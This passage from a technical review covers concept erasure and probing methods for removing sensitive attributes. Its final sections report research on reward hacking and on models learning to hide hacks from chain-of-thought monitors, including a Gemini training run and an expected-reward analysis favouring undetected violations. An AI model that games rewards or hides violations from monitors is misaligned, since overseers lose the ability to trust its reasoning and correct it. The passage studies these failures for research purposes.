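Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, so the score's average is the same for both labels. A representation that satisfies linear guardedness and keeps a linear signal about the label must therefore leak A among examples of at least one label.

The conflict remains even with a more powerful eraser. He and colleagues prove that if H is fully independent of A and β is not zero, any score that carries information about the label also depends on A among people with the same label. Even when β is zero, H can still leak A. For example, if H is Y xor A, it can be independent of A and still reveal A to anyone who knows Y.

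He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so β was about 0.77. The table shows the area under the curve for classifiers using representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The last column gives results for the remedy He and colleagues propose.

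| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

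The representations LEACE produced would have passed two common audits. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5. On new data, an attacker who saw only the representation scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771. LEACE also lowered the linear lung classifier's score by 0.176, but the nonlinear classifier's by only 0.021.

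Some of this leakage could have come from fitting the eraser on one set of patients and testing it on another. To check, He and colleagues also fitted LEACE to the same images used in the attack. A linear classifier given the diagnosis still scored 0.564 for one diagnosis and 0.530 for the other. With their own method, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483, so the conflict accounts for part of the leakage.

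Another method, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, made tube status easier to recover. It requires knowing each patient's status. Because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, the average difference includes much of what distinguishes a collapsed lung. Subtracting it leaves a trace in the representations of patients with a tube, which an attacker who knows the diagnosis can detect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a nonlinear attacker's score was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than with no erasure.

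He and colleagues ran a broader test on CelebA photographs, using representations from four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes, with one of each pair serving as the label. After LEACE, attackers who knew the label scored between 0.860 and 0.900 on average, depending on the network. LEACE had left 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original conditional leakage above chance. Most of this was nonlinear and had little to do with β, since nonlinear attackers scored about as well without the label. The conflict concerns the smaller, linear part. With CLIP, one of the four networks, a linear attacker who knew the label scored 0.579 on average across all pairs and 0.619 across the most strongly associated third.

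### Erasing the attribute within each label

The proposed remedy, task-conditional LEACE, equalizes the groups' averages within each label instead of across the population. It uses the LEACE formula but removes up to two directions, one that covaries with A among people with Y = 1 and another among people with Y = 0. It needs labels and attributes only during fitting.

On the X-rays, this method avoided 76 percent of the accuracy loss that LEACE caused in the linear lung classifier, with about the same conditional leakage. On CelebA, it helped mainly where the label and attribute were strongly associated. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and for weakly associated pairs the method did slightly worse than LEACE.

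The method also leaves nonlinear traces, so attackers could still identify patients with a tube. It had few examples to learn from, because only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

Developers also have to decide which dependence to remove. Task-conditional erasure deliberately keeps an overall difference of β(m₁ − m₀) between the groups. This suits a hospital that accepts whatever the diagnosis reveals about treatment, but not developers who want a guarantee of equal average scores in both groups.

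### Erasers that target nonlinear dependence

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, described nonlinear erasure as largely an open problem. Some earlier methods used a kernel to map H into a larger space and erased A linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against linear classifiers in that space. A nonlinear classifier in the same space can still recover A.

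Their own eraser, Obliviator, trains a new encoder on top of a finished model's representations and alternates between two steps:

1. Train the encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and A, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. If task labels are available, also keep the HSIC with those high.
2. Rearrange the output so that information unrelated to A is easier for the next encoder to preserve.

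Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on gender in biographies and race in tweets, using the most accurate of several nonlinear probes to recover the attribute. After the best earlier methods, probe accuracy was still 8 to 12 points above chance with BERT's original representations and 12 to 14 points above chance with versions of BERT fine-tuned for the task. Obliviator brought probe accuracy close to chance in every case, but it also reduced task accuracy, particularly without task labels. This loss of task accuracy was larger when the groups were unevenly distributed across the task labels. It was smaller with representations from some larger language models, so part of the loss depends on how a model encodes the attribute.

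Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost with a simpler design. Their encoder turns H into an erased representation Z, and a decoder reconstructs H from Z and A together. Training lowers

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, A)

This method gives the decoder A, as Moyer and colleagues' method does, so Z doesn't need to contain it. When probes could predict gender from BERT's representations of biographies with only about 56 percent accuracy, close to the 53.7 percent from always guessing the larger group, professions could still be predicted with 74 percent accuracy using this method. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was about 56 percent without task labels and 61 percent with them.

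Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z keeps everything in H except A. The proof assumes that H combines A with other information that is independent of A. It does not show that training achieves this ideal result, so they tested independence on new data using HSIC. For each sample size, they drew 20 separate samples of tweets and counted how often the test detected that the representation still depended on race.

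| Tweets per sample | Original BERT | Erased, mention data | Erased, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the representation were independent of race, the test would wrongly detect dependence in about one sample in 20. The remaining dependence is small, since HSIC on the mention data had fallen by a factor of at least 84, but an attacker with enough data could find it. The choice of probe also mattered. On the mention data, where guessing is right about 50 percent of the time, one neural network predicted race with 52.9 percent accuracy, while a method that compared each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3 percent.

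Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering an attribute without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. An erasure method that can't decrypt it couldn't identify what to remove, but someone with the key could still read it.

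### What happens if a network trains on erased data?

Most of these experiments edit the representations of a trained model. Belrose and colleagues suggest building erasure into training, but they do not know whether the network would still retain the attribute by encoding it nonlinearly.

Quirke and Belrose (2025) studied a related case in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, using LEACE to remove linear information about the correct class from images before training networks to predict that class. Every kind of network they tried learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, but the networks still learned from the remaining nonlinear information. Making the networks wider did not remove the disadvantage.

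They also tried a stronger eraser, QLEACE, which equalizes the variances and covariances of the classes as well as their averages. It would remove the difference in variance between the two groups in the example where H is 1, 0 or −1, but it applies a different transformation to each class, which can itself leave a trace of the class. Simple networks learned more slowly from the edited images. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also learned slowly at first, but their loss dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data. They ended with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images because they had learned to recognize the traces the eraser had added.

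## Does a probe at chance show that the model has stopped using the attribute?

No, a model can still use an attribute when a probe for it is at chance. The probe only tests whether the attribute is readable from a representation, and a model such as the xor model can use an attribute that isn't. Removal methods that push a probe towards chance can even make a model start using an attribute it didn't use before.

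A probe can score at chance because it failed to learn a signal that is present. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, trained neural classifiers to tell two groups of users apart from lists of items. Averaging one feature over each list would have given an area under the curve of about 0.6. After the researchers added a few columns of noise, the classifiers routinely failed to beat 0.5 on lists of ten or more items. The researchers suspect that some published recommender systems scored a perfect 0.5 because the probe had overfitted, or because the test users were also in the training data.

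### A probe learns the task's features too

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) calls a feature, meaning one number in the representation, concept-causal if changing the attribute, and the input along with it, would change that number. Developers want to delete concept-causal features and keep the ones the task needs. They usually can't observe which are which, so they train a probe and remove the features it uses.

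Kumar and colleagues prove that this can go wrong even in conditions that favour the probe. Suppose a representation stores gender and profession in separate features, g and m, and g alone identifies everyone's gender. Training maximizes the probe's margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest person. (Logistic regression approaches the same solution if a boundary can separate the groups and training runs long enough.)

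Suppose there are three women and three men. The table shows the two values for each woman. Each man has the same values as one of the women, but with both signs reversed.

| g | m | Distance from boundary, probe using g | Distance from boundary, probe using g and m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.13 |

The second probe computes (2g + m)/√5. Both probes are always right, but the second has the larger margin, so training produces it. The trained probe therefore uses profession to predict gender, although this doesn't make it more accurate.

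The lemma applies whenever the task's features separate the two genders among the people closest to the first probe's boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards those features moves these people further from the boundary, and everyone else is already far enough away that the tilt doesn't bring them too close. By the same argument, a profession classifier can learn to use gender even when profession features alone would give perfect accuracy.

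### Removing gender can make a fair classifier unfair

Suppose a classifier predicts these six people's professions from the sign of m. It is always right and does not use gender. One round of null-space projection, the method behind INLP, deletes the direction that the gender probe uses. This replaces the profession feature m with

(4m − 2g)/5

The classifier's weights have not changed, but its input now mixes profession with gender. Before the projection, the woman with g = 3 and m = 1 and the man with g = −2 and m = 1 both scored 1. She now scores −0.4, so the classifier gets her profession wrong, and he scores 1.6.

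The projection hasn't removed gender either, because a linear probe can still identify four of the six people's genders from what remains. A second round would remove the only direction left and set every representation to zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, enough rounds destroy all the information in a representation.

They conjecture that other methods based on probes fail in similar ways. LEACE does not train a probe, but it would still change the profession score here to (48m − 8g)/49. This changes nobody's predicted profession, but it makes the score depend on gender. Women have a higher average m in this example, so only a correction for gender can equalize the average scores without discarding m.

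### An adversary at 50 percent can face a model that uses gender

Adversarial removal has a related problem. Suppose the encoder combines g and m into a single score, and the profession classifier and the adversary both predict from the sign of that score. The table compares two such encoders on four people.

| Person | g | m | Score using m | Score using g and m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, first profession | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
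| Man, first profession | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Man, second profession | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| Woman, second profession | 1 | −2 | −2 | −1.34 |

With either encoder, the profession classifier is always right and the adversary is right half the time. The second encoder, which computes (g + 2m)/√5, has the larger margin for profession, so training the profession classifier favours it. That encoder still uses gender. If a woman (g = 1) and a man (g = −1) both had m = 0.4, she would score 0.80 and he would score −0.09, so the classifier would assign them different professions.

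A better adversary would not help in this example. The first encoder never uses gender, but it gives each person a different score, so a flexible probe could identify everyone's gender. The second encoder does use gender, but it gives both genders the same scores, so no probe could recover gender from them.

Kumar and colleagues prove that an encoder like the second one exists under conditions similar to the lemma's. With further assumptions about the people closest to the boundary, this encoder also has a lower combined loss than the clean encoder, so adversarial training moves away from the clean solution. The proofs assume linear classifiers, a maximized margin and a fixed representation that stores the attribute and the task in separate features. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so they also ran experiments that did not impose them.

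### Measuring use where the attribute and the label disagree

Their main measure of use is the spuriousness score. If most contradictions in a dataset contain a negation such as "never", a model can use negation as a shortcut. It will then tend to fail on the minority groups, where the correlation breaks: contradictions without negation, and negations without a contradiction. The score compares its accuracy there with that of a clean classifier, one that does not use the attribute:

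spuriousness = |1 − minority accuracy of the model / minority accuracy of a clean classifier|

If the clean classifier gets 80 percent of the minority cases right and the model gets 60 percent right, the score is 0.25. The researchers train the clean classifier on examples that all have the same value of the attribute, such as sentence pairs without negation, so the attribute can't help predict the label.

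The experiments covered three real tasks and one artificial task. One real task was to detect contradictions, with negation as the attribute. The other two used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute. The artificial task was to detect number words in sentences whose length correlated with the label. The researchers varied κ, the share of examples in which the attribute matched the label. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation.

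They first applied INLP to clean classifiers, which did not use the attribute, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. On the artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to 50 percent at every κ, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, accuracy fell to chance at every κ above 0.5. On the tweets, it ended below 60 percent for the same values of κ.

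Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. The researchers changed the length of the artificial sentences directly and measured how far the classifier's predicted probability moved. With κ at 0.8, it moved by about 25 percentage points at the stage when accuracy began to drop. That was more than before INLP, so stopping there would have left a classifier that relied more on length than the original did.

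Adversarial training also failed, even at the penalty weight that removed the attribute best. On the contradiction task, it lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero. The probe's accuracy stopped falling at about κ. We would expect that accuracy if only the task's features remained, because they predict the attribute through the correlation, but a representation that still contains the attribute's own features can give the same accuracy. On the tweets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score. On the artificial task, the score was zero after ordinary training and above zero after adversarial training. When adversarial training started from a clean contradiction classifier, the score rose at every κ.

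The spuriousness score agreed fairly well with the direct test on the artificial task, with a correlation of 0.83. But the score can be zero even when a model uses the attribute, as in the four-person example, where the encoder that uses gender gets everyone right. It can also be high when a model doesn't use the attribute, because a method that damages the task's features also lowers accuracy in the minority groups. An INLP classifier reduced to guessing would have a high score whether or not it used the attribute.

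### Does less leakage go with fairer predictions?

Developers often remove an attribute from a representation, hoping to make predictions fairer. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, tested whether this works, using eight training methods. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, with the author's dialect as a stand-in for ethnicity, and predicting a person's profession from a biography, with gender as the attribute. In the table, fairness is 100 minus the typical gap between the groups in how often the classifier recognizes members of a class. The leakage figures come from nonlinear probes.

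| Method | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.2 | 87.9 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 85.6 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Adversaries | 90.4 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Resampling the data | 90.6 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Giving the model the attribute | 90.1 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Contrastive penalty | 88.1 | 54.2 | 84.3 | 76.3 |

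The contrastive penalty discourages representations that cluster by group. The model trained with it had by far the lowest leakage on both tasks, but its predictions on the biographies were slightly less fair than those from ordinary training. The model that received the attribute directly was among the fairest on both tasks.

Shen and colleagues report correlations between fair representations and fair predictions of 0.072 on the tweets and −0.222 on the biographies. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the researchers fitted distributions to only five runs of each method and then drew 20,000 simulated results from each group of methods. The simulation adds no evidence beyond those runs. The table is more convincing, since it shows that a model can make fair predictions with complete leakage and less fair ones with much less leakage.

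Machado de Freitas and Geiger (2022), in *FUNCK*, found the opposite pattern. They trained more than 6,000 models on four tabular datasets, using related methods that limit how much a representation reveals. On data about credit card customers, every method they compared showed more leakage when the gap in positive predictions between men and women was larger.

The two results are compatible. Machado de Freitas and Geiger compared methods that all act on the representation, while Shen and colleagues included some that change predictions in other ways. The studies also measured different kinds of fairness. Low leakage across the whole population limits the gap in prediction rates between groups, but not the gaps among people with the same label, which Shen and colleagues measured. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out that those gaps close if the groups' representations match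 completely within each class. Most methods leave some leakage, and then the predictions depend on whether and how the model uses it.

Vassøy and colleagues found the same with film recommendations. Training for neutral representations made recommendations more similar between groups, but the recommendations stopped revealing users' gender and age while probes on the representations still scored about 0.6. Models with equal leakage from their representations could also differ in how much their recommendations revealed. They conclude that leakage is at best an upper limit on how much the attribute can influence the output.

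Even that limit applies only to differences between groups. In the four-person example, leakage is zero and the groups receive the same scores, yet gender affects every score. Researchers have to intervene to detect this kind of use.

### Changing the attribute in the input

The most direct test is to change the attribute in the input and see whether the output changes. Kumar and colleagues could do this with sentence length because they had generated the sentences. They note that nobody knows exactly which changes to make for most sensitive attributes. Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography leaves the word choice, hobbies and career history unchanged, so a model that infers gender from those would pass the test while still using gender.

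Machado de Freitas and Geiger's predictors received the attribute as a separate input, so the researchers could flip it or set it halfway between the two groups. Setting it halfway consistently reduced the gap in predictions and kept accuracy about the same. This shows that the predictors used the input, but the test wouldn't have detected any further use of the attribute through the representation.

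The test can also give false positives. Kumar and colleagues lengthened sentences by adding the word "pad" ten times, so a classifier could have reacted to that word rather than to length. Averaging the changes in output can also hide a model's use of the attribute. In the xor model, changing A raises the output for half the people and lowers it for the other half, so the average change is zero. Testers should measure the size of the change for each person.

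### Removing the attribute inside the network

When researchers can't change the input cleanly, they can edit the representation instead. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how well the model still predicted words. If the model relied on a property, removing it should lower accuracy. The control removed the same number of random directions.

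| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 | – |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

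Probes could detect phrase boundaries with more than 80 percent accuracy, but removing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in a modern model, Qwen3 14B. Researchers could often read a concept's parent category from the concept's representation, but editing the directions that encoded the category only weakly changed the model's word predictions.

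The size of the effect depends heavily on the eraser. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three, so those drops are not evidence of use. With LEACE, removing the property did more damage than removing random directions in all three, but much less than it had with INLP. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 86.8 percent, compared with 8.7 percent after INLP. The LEACE result suggests that BERT relies moderately on grammatical relations, while the INLP result would have suggested that it can do almost nothing without them.

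Kumar and colleagues object that amnesic probing can indicate that a model uses an attribute when it doesn't. Their clean classifiers did not use the attribute, yet INLP made the classifiers' accuracy collapse. Comparison with the random control may not reveal this error. Removing random directions leaves the task's features mostly intact, whereas targeted removal also takes out task features that correlate with the attribute, so it does more damage even if the model doesn't use the attribute.

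In a second control, Elazar and colleagues give the true value of the attribute back to the model and retrain its last step. If accuracy does not recover, the eraser also removed something else. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent. But recovery doesn't prove that the original model used the attribute. When the attribute correlates with the label, the retrained step can use it as a substitute for task features that the eraser removed.

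The test can also miss cases where the model does use the property. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces that later layers may still use, and editing the last layer can't show what earlier layers did with the property. Elazar and colleagues apply their test only when a probe succeeds, because they reason that a model can't use information that a probe can't predict better than chance. That reasoning holds only for the best possible probe and only for use by later layers, so a linear probe at chance isn't enough to support it.

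Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found information that affected a model's output even though probes read it poorly. They trained an image network to count shapes, then used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one image to another. In the middle layers, probes could not read the total count accurately from the positions that held a shape. But copying the state at one shape's position from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from these positions with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the state there no longer changed the answer.

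According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, patching tests whether a piece of information is enough to produce a behaviour, while amnesic probing tests what happens without it. But patching copies everything stored at a position, so it doesn't identify which information mattered. Huang and Chang note that the middle positions may have carried an intermediate signal instead of the count. To show that a model uses a particular attribute, researchers would have to copy only the part of the state that encodes it, which requires knowing how the model encodes it.

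## What happens when the penalty falls on a visible sign of use?

In most experiments, the visible sign fades but the model keeps using the information. Developers may penalize the attention a model gives to certain words, the importance score of an input, or a remark in the model's written reasoning, because they take these as evidence of use. But a model can also lower the penalty by using the information without producing the sign. The penalty stops the model from using the information when the model has no other way to keep its accuracy, which seems to have happened in a few small networks.

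### A penalty on attention

A network with attention turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, the word's vector, and combines the vectors into a weighted sum:

c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The attention weights α add up to 1, and the network predicts the label from c. Words with large weights seem to contribute more, so researchers have read the weights as a sign of what a prediction depends on. Some have audited occupation classifiers for gender bias by checking how much attention falls on words such as "she".

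In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested whether attention still shows which words a model uses when training penalizes that attention. They added a loss term that grows with the total attention on a chosen set of words. In one task, networks classified short biographies as describing surgeons or other physicians. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male non-surgeons, so gender words helped predict the occupation.

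The table shows results for their simplest network, which applies attention directly to the word vectors. All figures are percentages, and "attention" means the share of the network's attention that falls on the penalized words.

| Task | Penalized words | Accuracy with the words deleted | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
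| Surgeon or physician | Gender words | 93.8 | 96.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Gender of a biography's subject | Gender words | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Admission, from a reference letter | Student's rank and percentile | 74.2 | 77.5 | 2.3 | 76.9 | 0.1 |
| Sentiment of a film review | The whole review | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 8.7 |

In the first three tasks, attention on the penalized words fell almost to zero and accuracy barely changed. Pruthi and colleagues also asked three graduate students to judge predictions from two recurrent networks, one trained with the penalty and one without, with the most attended words highlighted. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions from the network trained without the penalty and none from the other, although both networks relied on gender and were about 96 percent accurate.

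### What the comparison with deletion proves

If a network doesn't use the gender words, its predictions depend only on the rest of the biography, so apart from luck it can't be more accurate than the best possible model that never sees those words. The penalized network got 96.2 percent of the test biographies right, and the same kind of network trained without gender words got 93.8 percent. The difference is about 120 of the 5,037 biographies, too many to be explained by luck.

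However, the 93.8 percent came from one network, and a better one might do more with the remaining words. BERT, a much more capable model, reached 95.0 percent without the gender words, and the simple penalized network still did better. The second task provides even stronger evidence, because the researchers had assigned its labels by looking at the pronouns. No network they trained without pronouns got above 72.8 percent, while the penalized one got 99.2 percent.

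The comparison can show that a penalized model uses the words, but it can't rule this out. A penalized model that is no more accurate than one trained without the words may still use them in ways that don't help predict the label. When an attribute is useless for the task, as race was in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets, deleting it doesn't reduce accuracy, so the comparison can't detect use.

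The results also don't show how often an attention penalty fails. Pruthi and colleagues saved a version of each network after every pass through the training data. They considered only versions whose accuracy had stayed within 2 percent of the original, and reported the one with the least attention on the penalized words. This selection favours networks that kept using the words. The results still support the paper's point that a network can put little attention on words and use them heavily.

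### How the information still gets through

A word's contribution to the sum is its weight times its vector. In the surgeon task, the weight on gender words fell by a factor of about 40, from 0.514 to 0.013. If the vectors for those words became 40 times as long, their contribution would not change. Pruthi and colleagues saw this kind of compensation in the simple network that identified gender, where the pronouns' vectors grew considerably during training. When they set the remaining 0.8 percent of attention on pronouns to exactly zero, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, which showed that the network had been getting nearly all of its useful information through that 0.8 percent.

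A recurrent network can use the pronouns without enlarging anything, because it mixes each word's information into neighbouring positions before attention applies. Attention on "practices" can therefore also pick up the "she" before it. With attention on pronouns set to zero, this network still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

Other ways around the penalty varied from one training run to the next. Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or reorder sequences of symbols and penalized attention on the correct input position. Depending only on their random starting weights, some networks shifted their attention by one or two positions, and others put all of it on the first position. A developer who blocked one network's workaround could therefore find that the next network used a different one.

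### When the penalty did remove the use

The film reviews are the exception in the table. The researchers added an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each review and penalized attention on the whole review, the only part that carried any sentiment. The simple network's accuracy fell to 48.4 percent, about the same as with the review deleted. The penalty had removed everything useful the network took from the review, even though 8.7 percent of its attention remained there.

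Larger networks kept more of their accuracy under the same penalty.

| Network | Accuracy with the review deleted | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attention | 48.9 | 70.7 | 48.4 |
| Recurrent | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 |

The recurrent network lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. BERT lost almost none, although its average attention on the review fell from 59 percent to less than 0.001 percent. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the two smaller networks had too few parameters to stay accurate while lowering their attention on the review. The task probably made this harder too, because sentiment depends on a large vocabulary, whereas a few enlarged vectors can preserve a person's gender.

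Pruthi and colleagues call the sentiment task their only outlier, but the recurrent network's result on the reference letters may be another. With the stronger penalty, its attention on the ranks fell, and its accuracy dropped from 77.5 to 74.2 percent, slightly below the 74.7 percent it reached without the ranks. This suggests that it also used the ranks less. With a weaker penalty, its attention on the ranks hardly fell and its accuracy was 76.9 percent.

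An attention penalty that works on a small network may thus fail on a larger one, which has more ways to carry the same information. A developer who tested the penalty only on the simple sentiment network would wrongly expect it to work on BERT.

### A penalty on an importance score

Importance scores estimate how much each input feature contributes to a model's predictions. One widely used score, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. To compute it, researchers give the model a person's features one at a time, filling in the missing ones with values from other people. They record how much the output changes when they add a given feature and average that change over every possible order. In a linear model, a feature with weight w and value x gets a score of w(x − x̄), where x̄ is the feature's average.

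Dimanov and colleagues (2020) retrained models with a penalty on the influence of a protected attribute. The attribute's reported importance fell, but the predictions barely changed. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, repeated the test with income predictions on the Adult census data. After retraining, the importance of sex was zero, but the old and new models made the same prediction for more than 98 percent of people. The gap in predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

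Unlike in the attention experiments, the score was accurate here. The retrained model ignored the sex field, so changing that field would not have changed any prediction. But the importance of marital status and of a field called "relationship" had gone up. The relationship field's values include "husband" and "wife", so it reveals many people's sex.

Suppose P is an exact copy of the attribute A. The models Ŷ = A and Ŷ = P then make identical predictions for everyone in the population, but A has all the importance in the first model and none in the second. A penalty on the importance of A would turn the first model into the second without reducing accuracy.

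The census result is harder to interpret than the toy example because marital status may predict income for reasons unrelated to sex. Begley and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to tell from the increased contribution of "relationship" to accuracy whether the model's reliance on it is legitimate. The shift after the penalty suggests that the model now uses these fields for at least part of what it had used the sex field for.

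Begley and colleagues propose a different score, which divides the gap between the groups among the features. The scores must add up to the whole gap, so moving importance from sex to a proxy leaves the total unchanged. This prevents a developer from mistaking the retrained model for one that satisfies demographic parity.

A total near zero doesn't show that the model ignores sex, because the model may be using sex to offset the effect of other features. Begley and colleagues also used adversarial training to correct a model until its predictions were nearly equal between the groups. The scores showed that marital status and other features still widened the gap between the groups' predictions, and that the corrected model offset this by using sex and "relationship", which narrowed the gap by almost the same amount.

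### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. During this stage, a model can learn reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The reasoning often mentions the hack, and developers may be tempted to penalize the mention.

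*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that optimizing a model's reasoning might make it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions, citing March 2025 work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI.

Google later measured the effect after accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one training run. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

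During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

The table below combines these figures. It starts from 100 hacks and assumes that the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions.

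| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks the reasoning does not mention | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled, while openly mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. Someone who judged the run by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about three fifths. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned most hacks, so it was still of some use to a monitor, but it had become a poor measure of how often the model hacked.

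In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the hacking vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but it doesn't show that the penalty increased hacking, since a model can also discover more hacks by training for longer.

Google could detect the silent hacks because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves, which did not depend on what the model wrote. In the attention experiments, the comparison with deletion serves as the second measure. Without such a measure, researchers cannot tell whether a penalty has stopped a behaviour or only hidden it.

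### Why training favours silence

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives of a model that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If a violation earns a reward of R, the monitor detects it with probability d, and the penalty is c, the expected reward is

R − d · c

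Suppose an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty is 2. The monitor catches the shortcut 90 percent of the time if the reasoning mentions it and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't.

| Behaviour | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

Under the penalty, the model earns more reward for doing the task honestly than for using the shortcut and mentioning it in its reasoning, but it earns the most for using the shortcut without mentioning it. Training can produce this behavior even if the model never plans to conceal anything. The model's reasoning varies between attempts, and when it happens to mention the shortcut less, it loses less reward, so training makes such reasoning more common.

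Honesty is the better strategy in this example only if d · c is greater than 0.6 for the silent shortcut. Developers could meet this condition by raising the penalty above 6 or by improving the monitor until it catches more than 30 percent of silent shortcuts. The same holds whether the monitor reads text or a probe reads the model's internal states. But if further training lowers detection to 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed 12. Baum accepts that better monitors help, but argues that they lead to a cat-and-mouse game in which more training can make a model less safe.

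According to Baum, a similar incentive can produce motivated reasoning even when the reward never evaluates the reasoning directly. The text may therefore be misleading even if the penalty is not applied to it.

### Can a penalty on reasoning be harmless?

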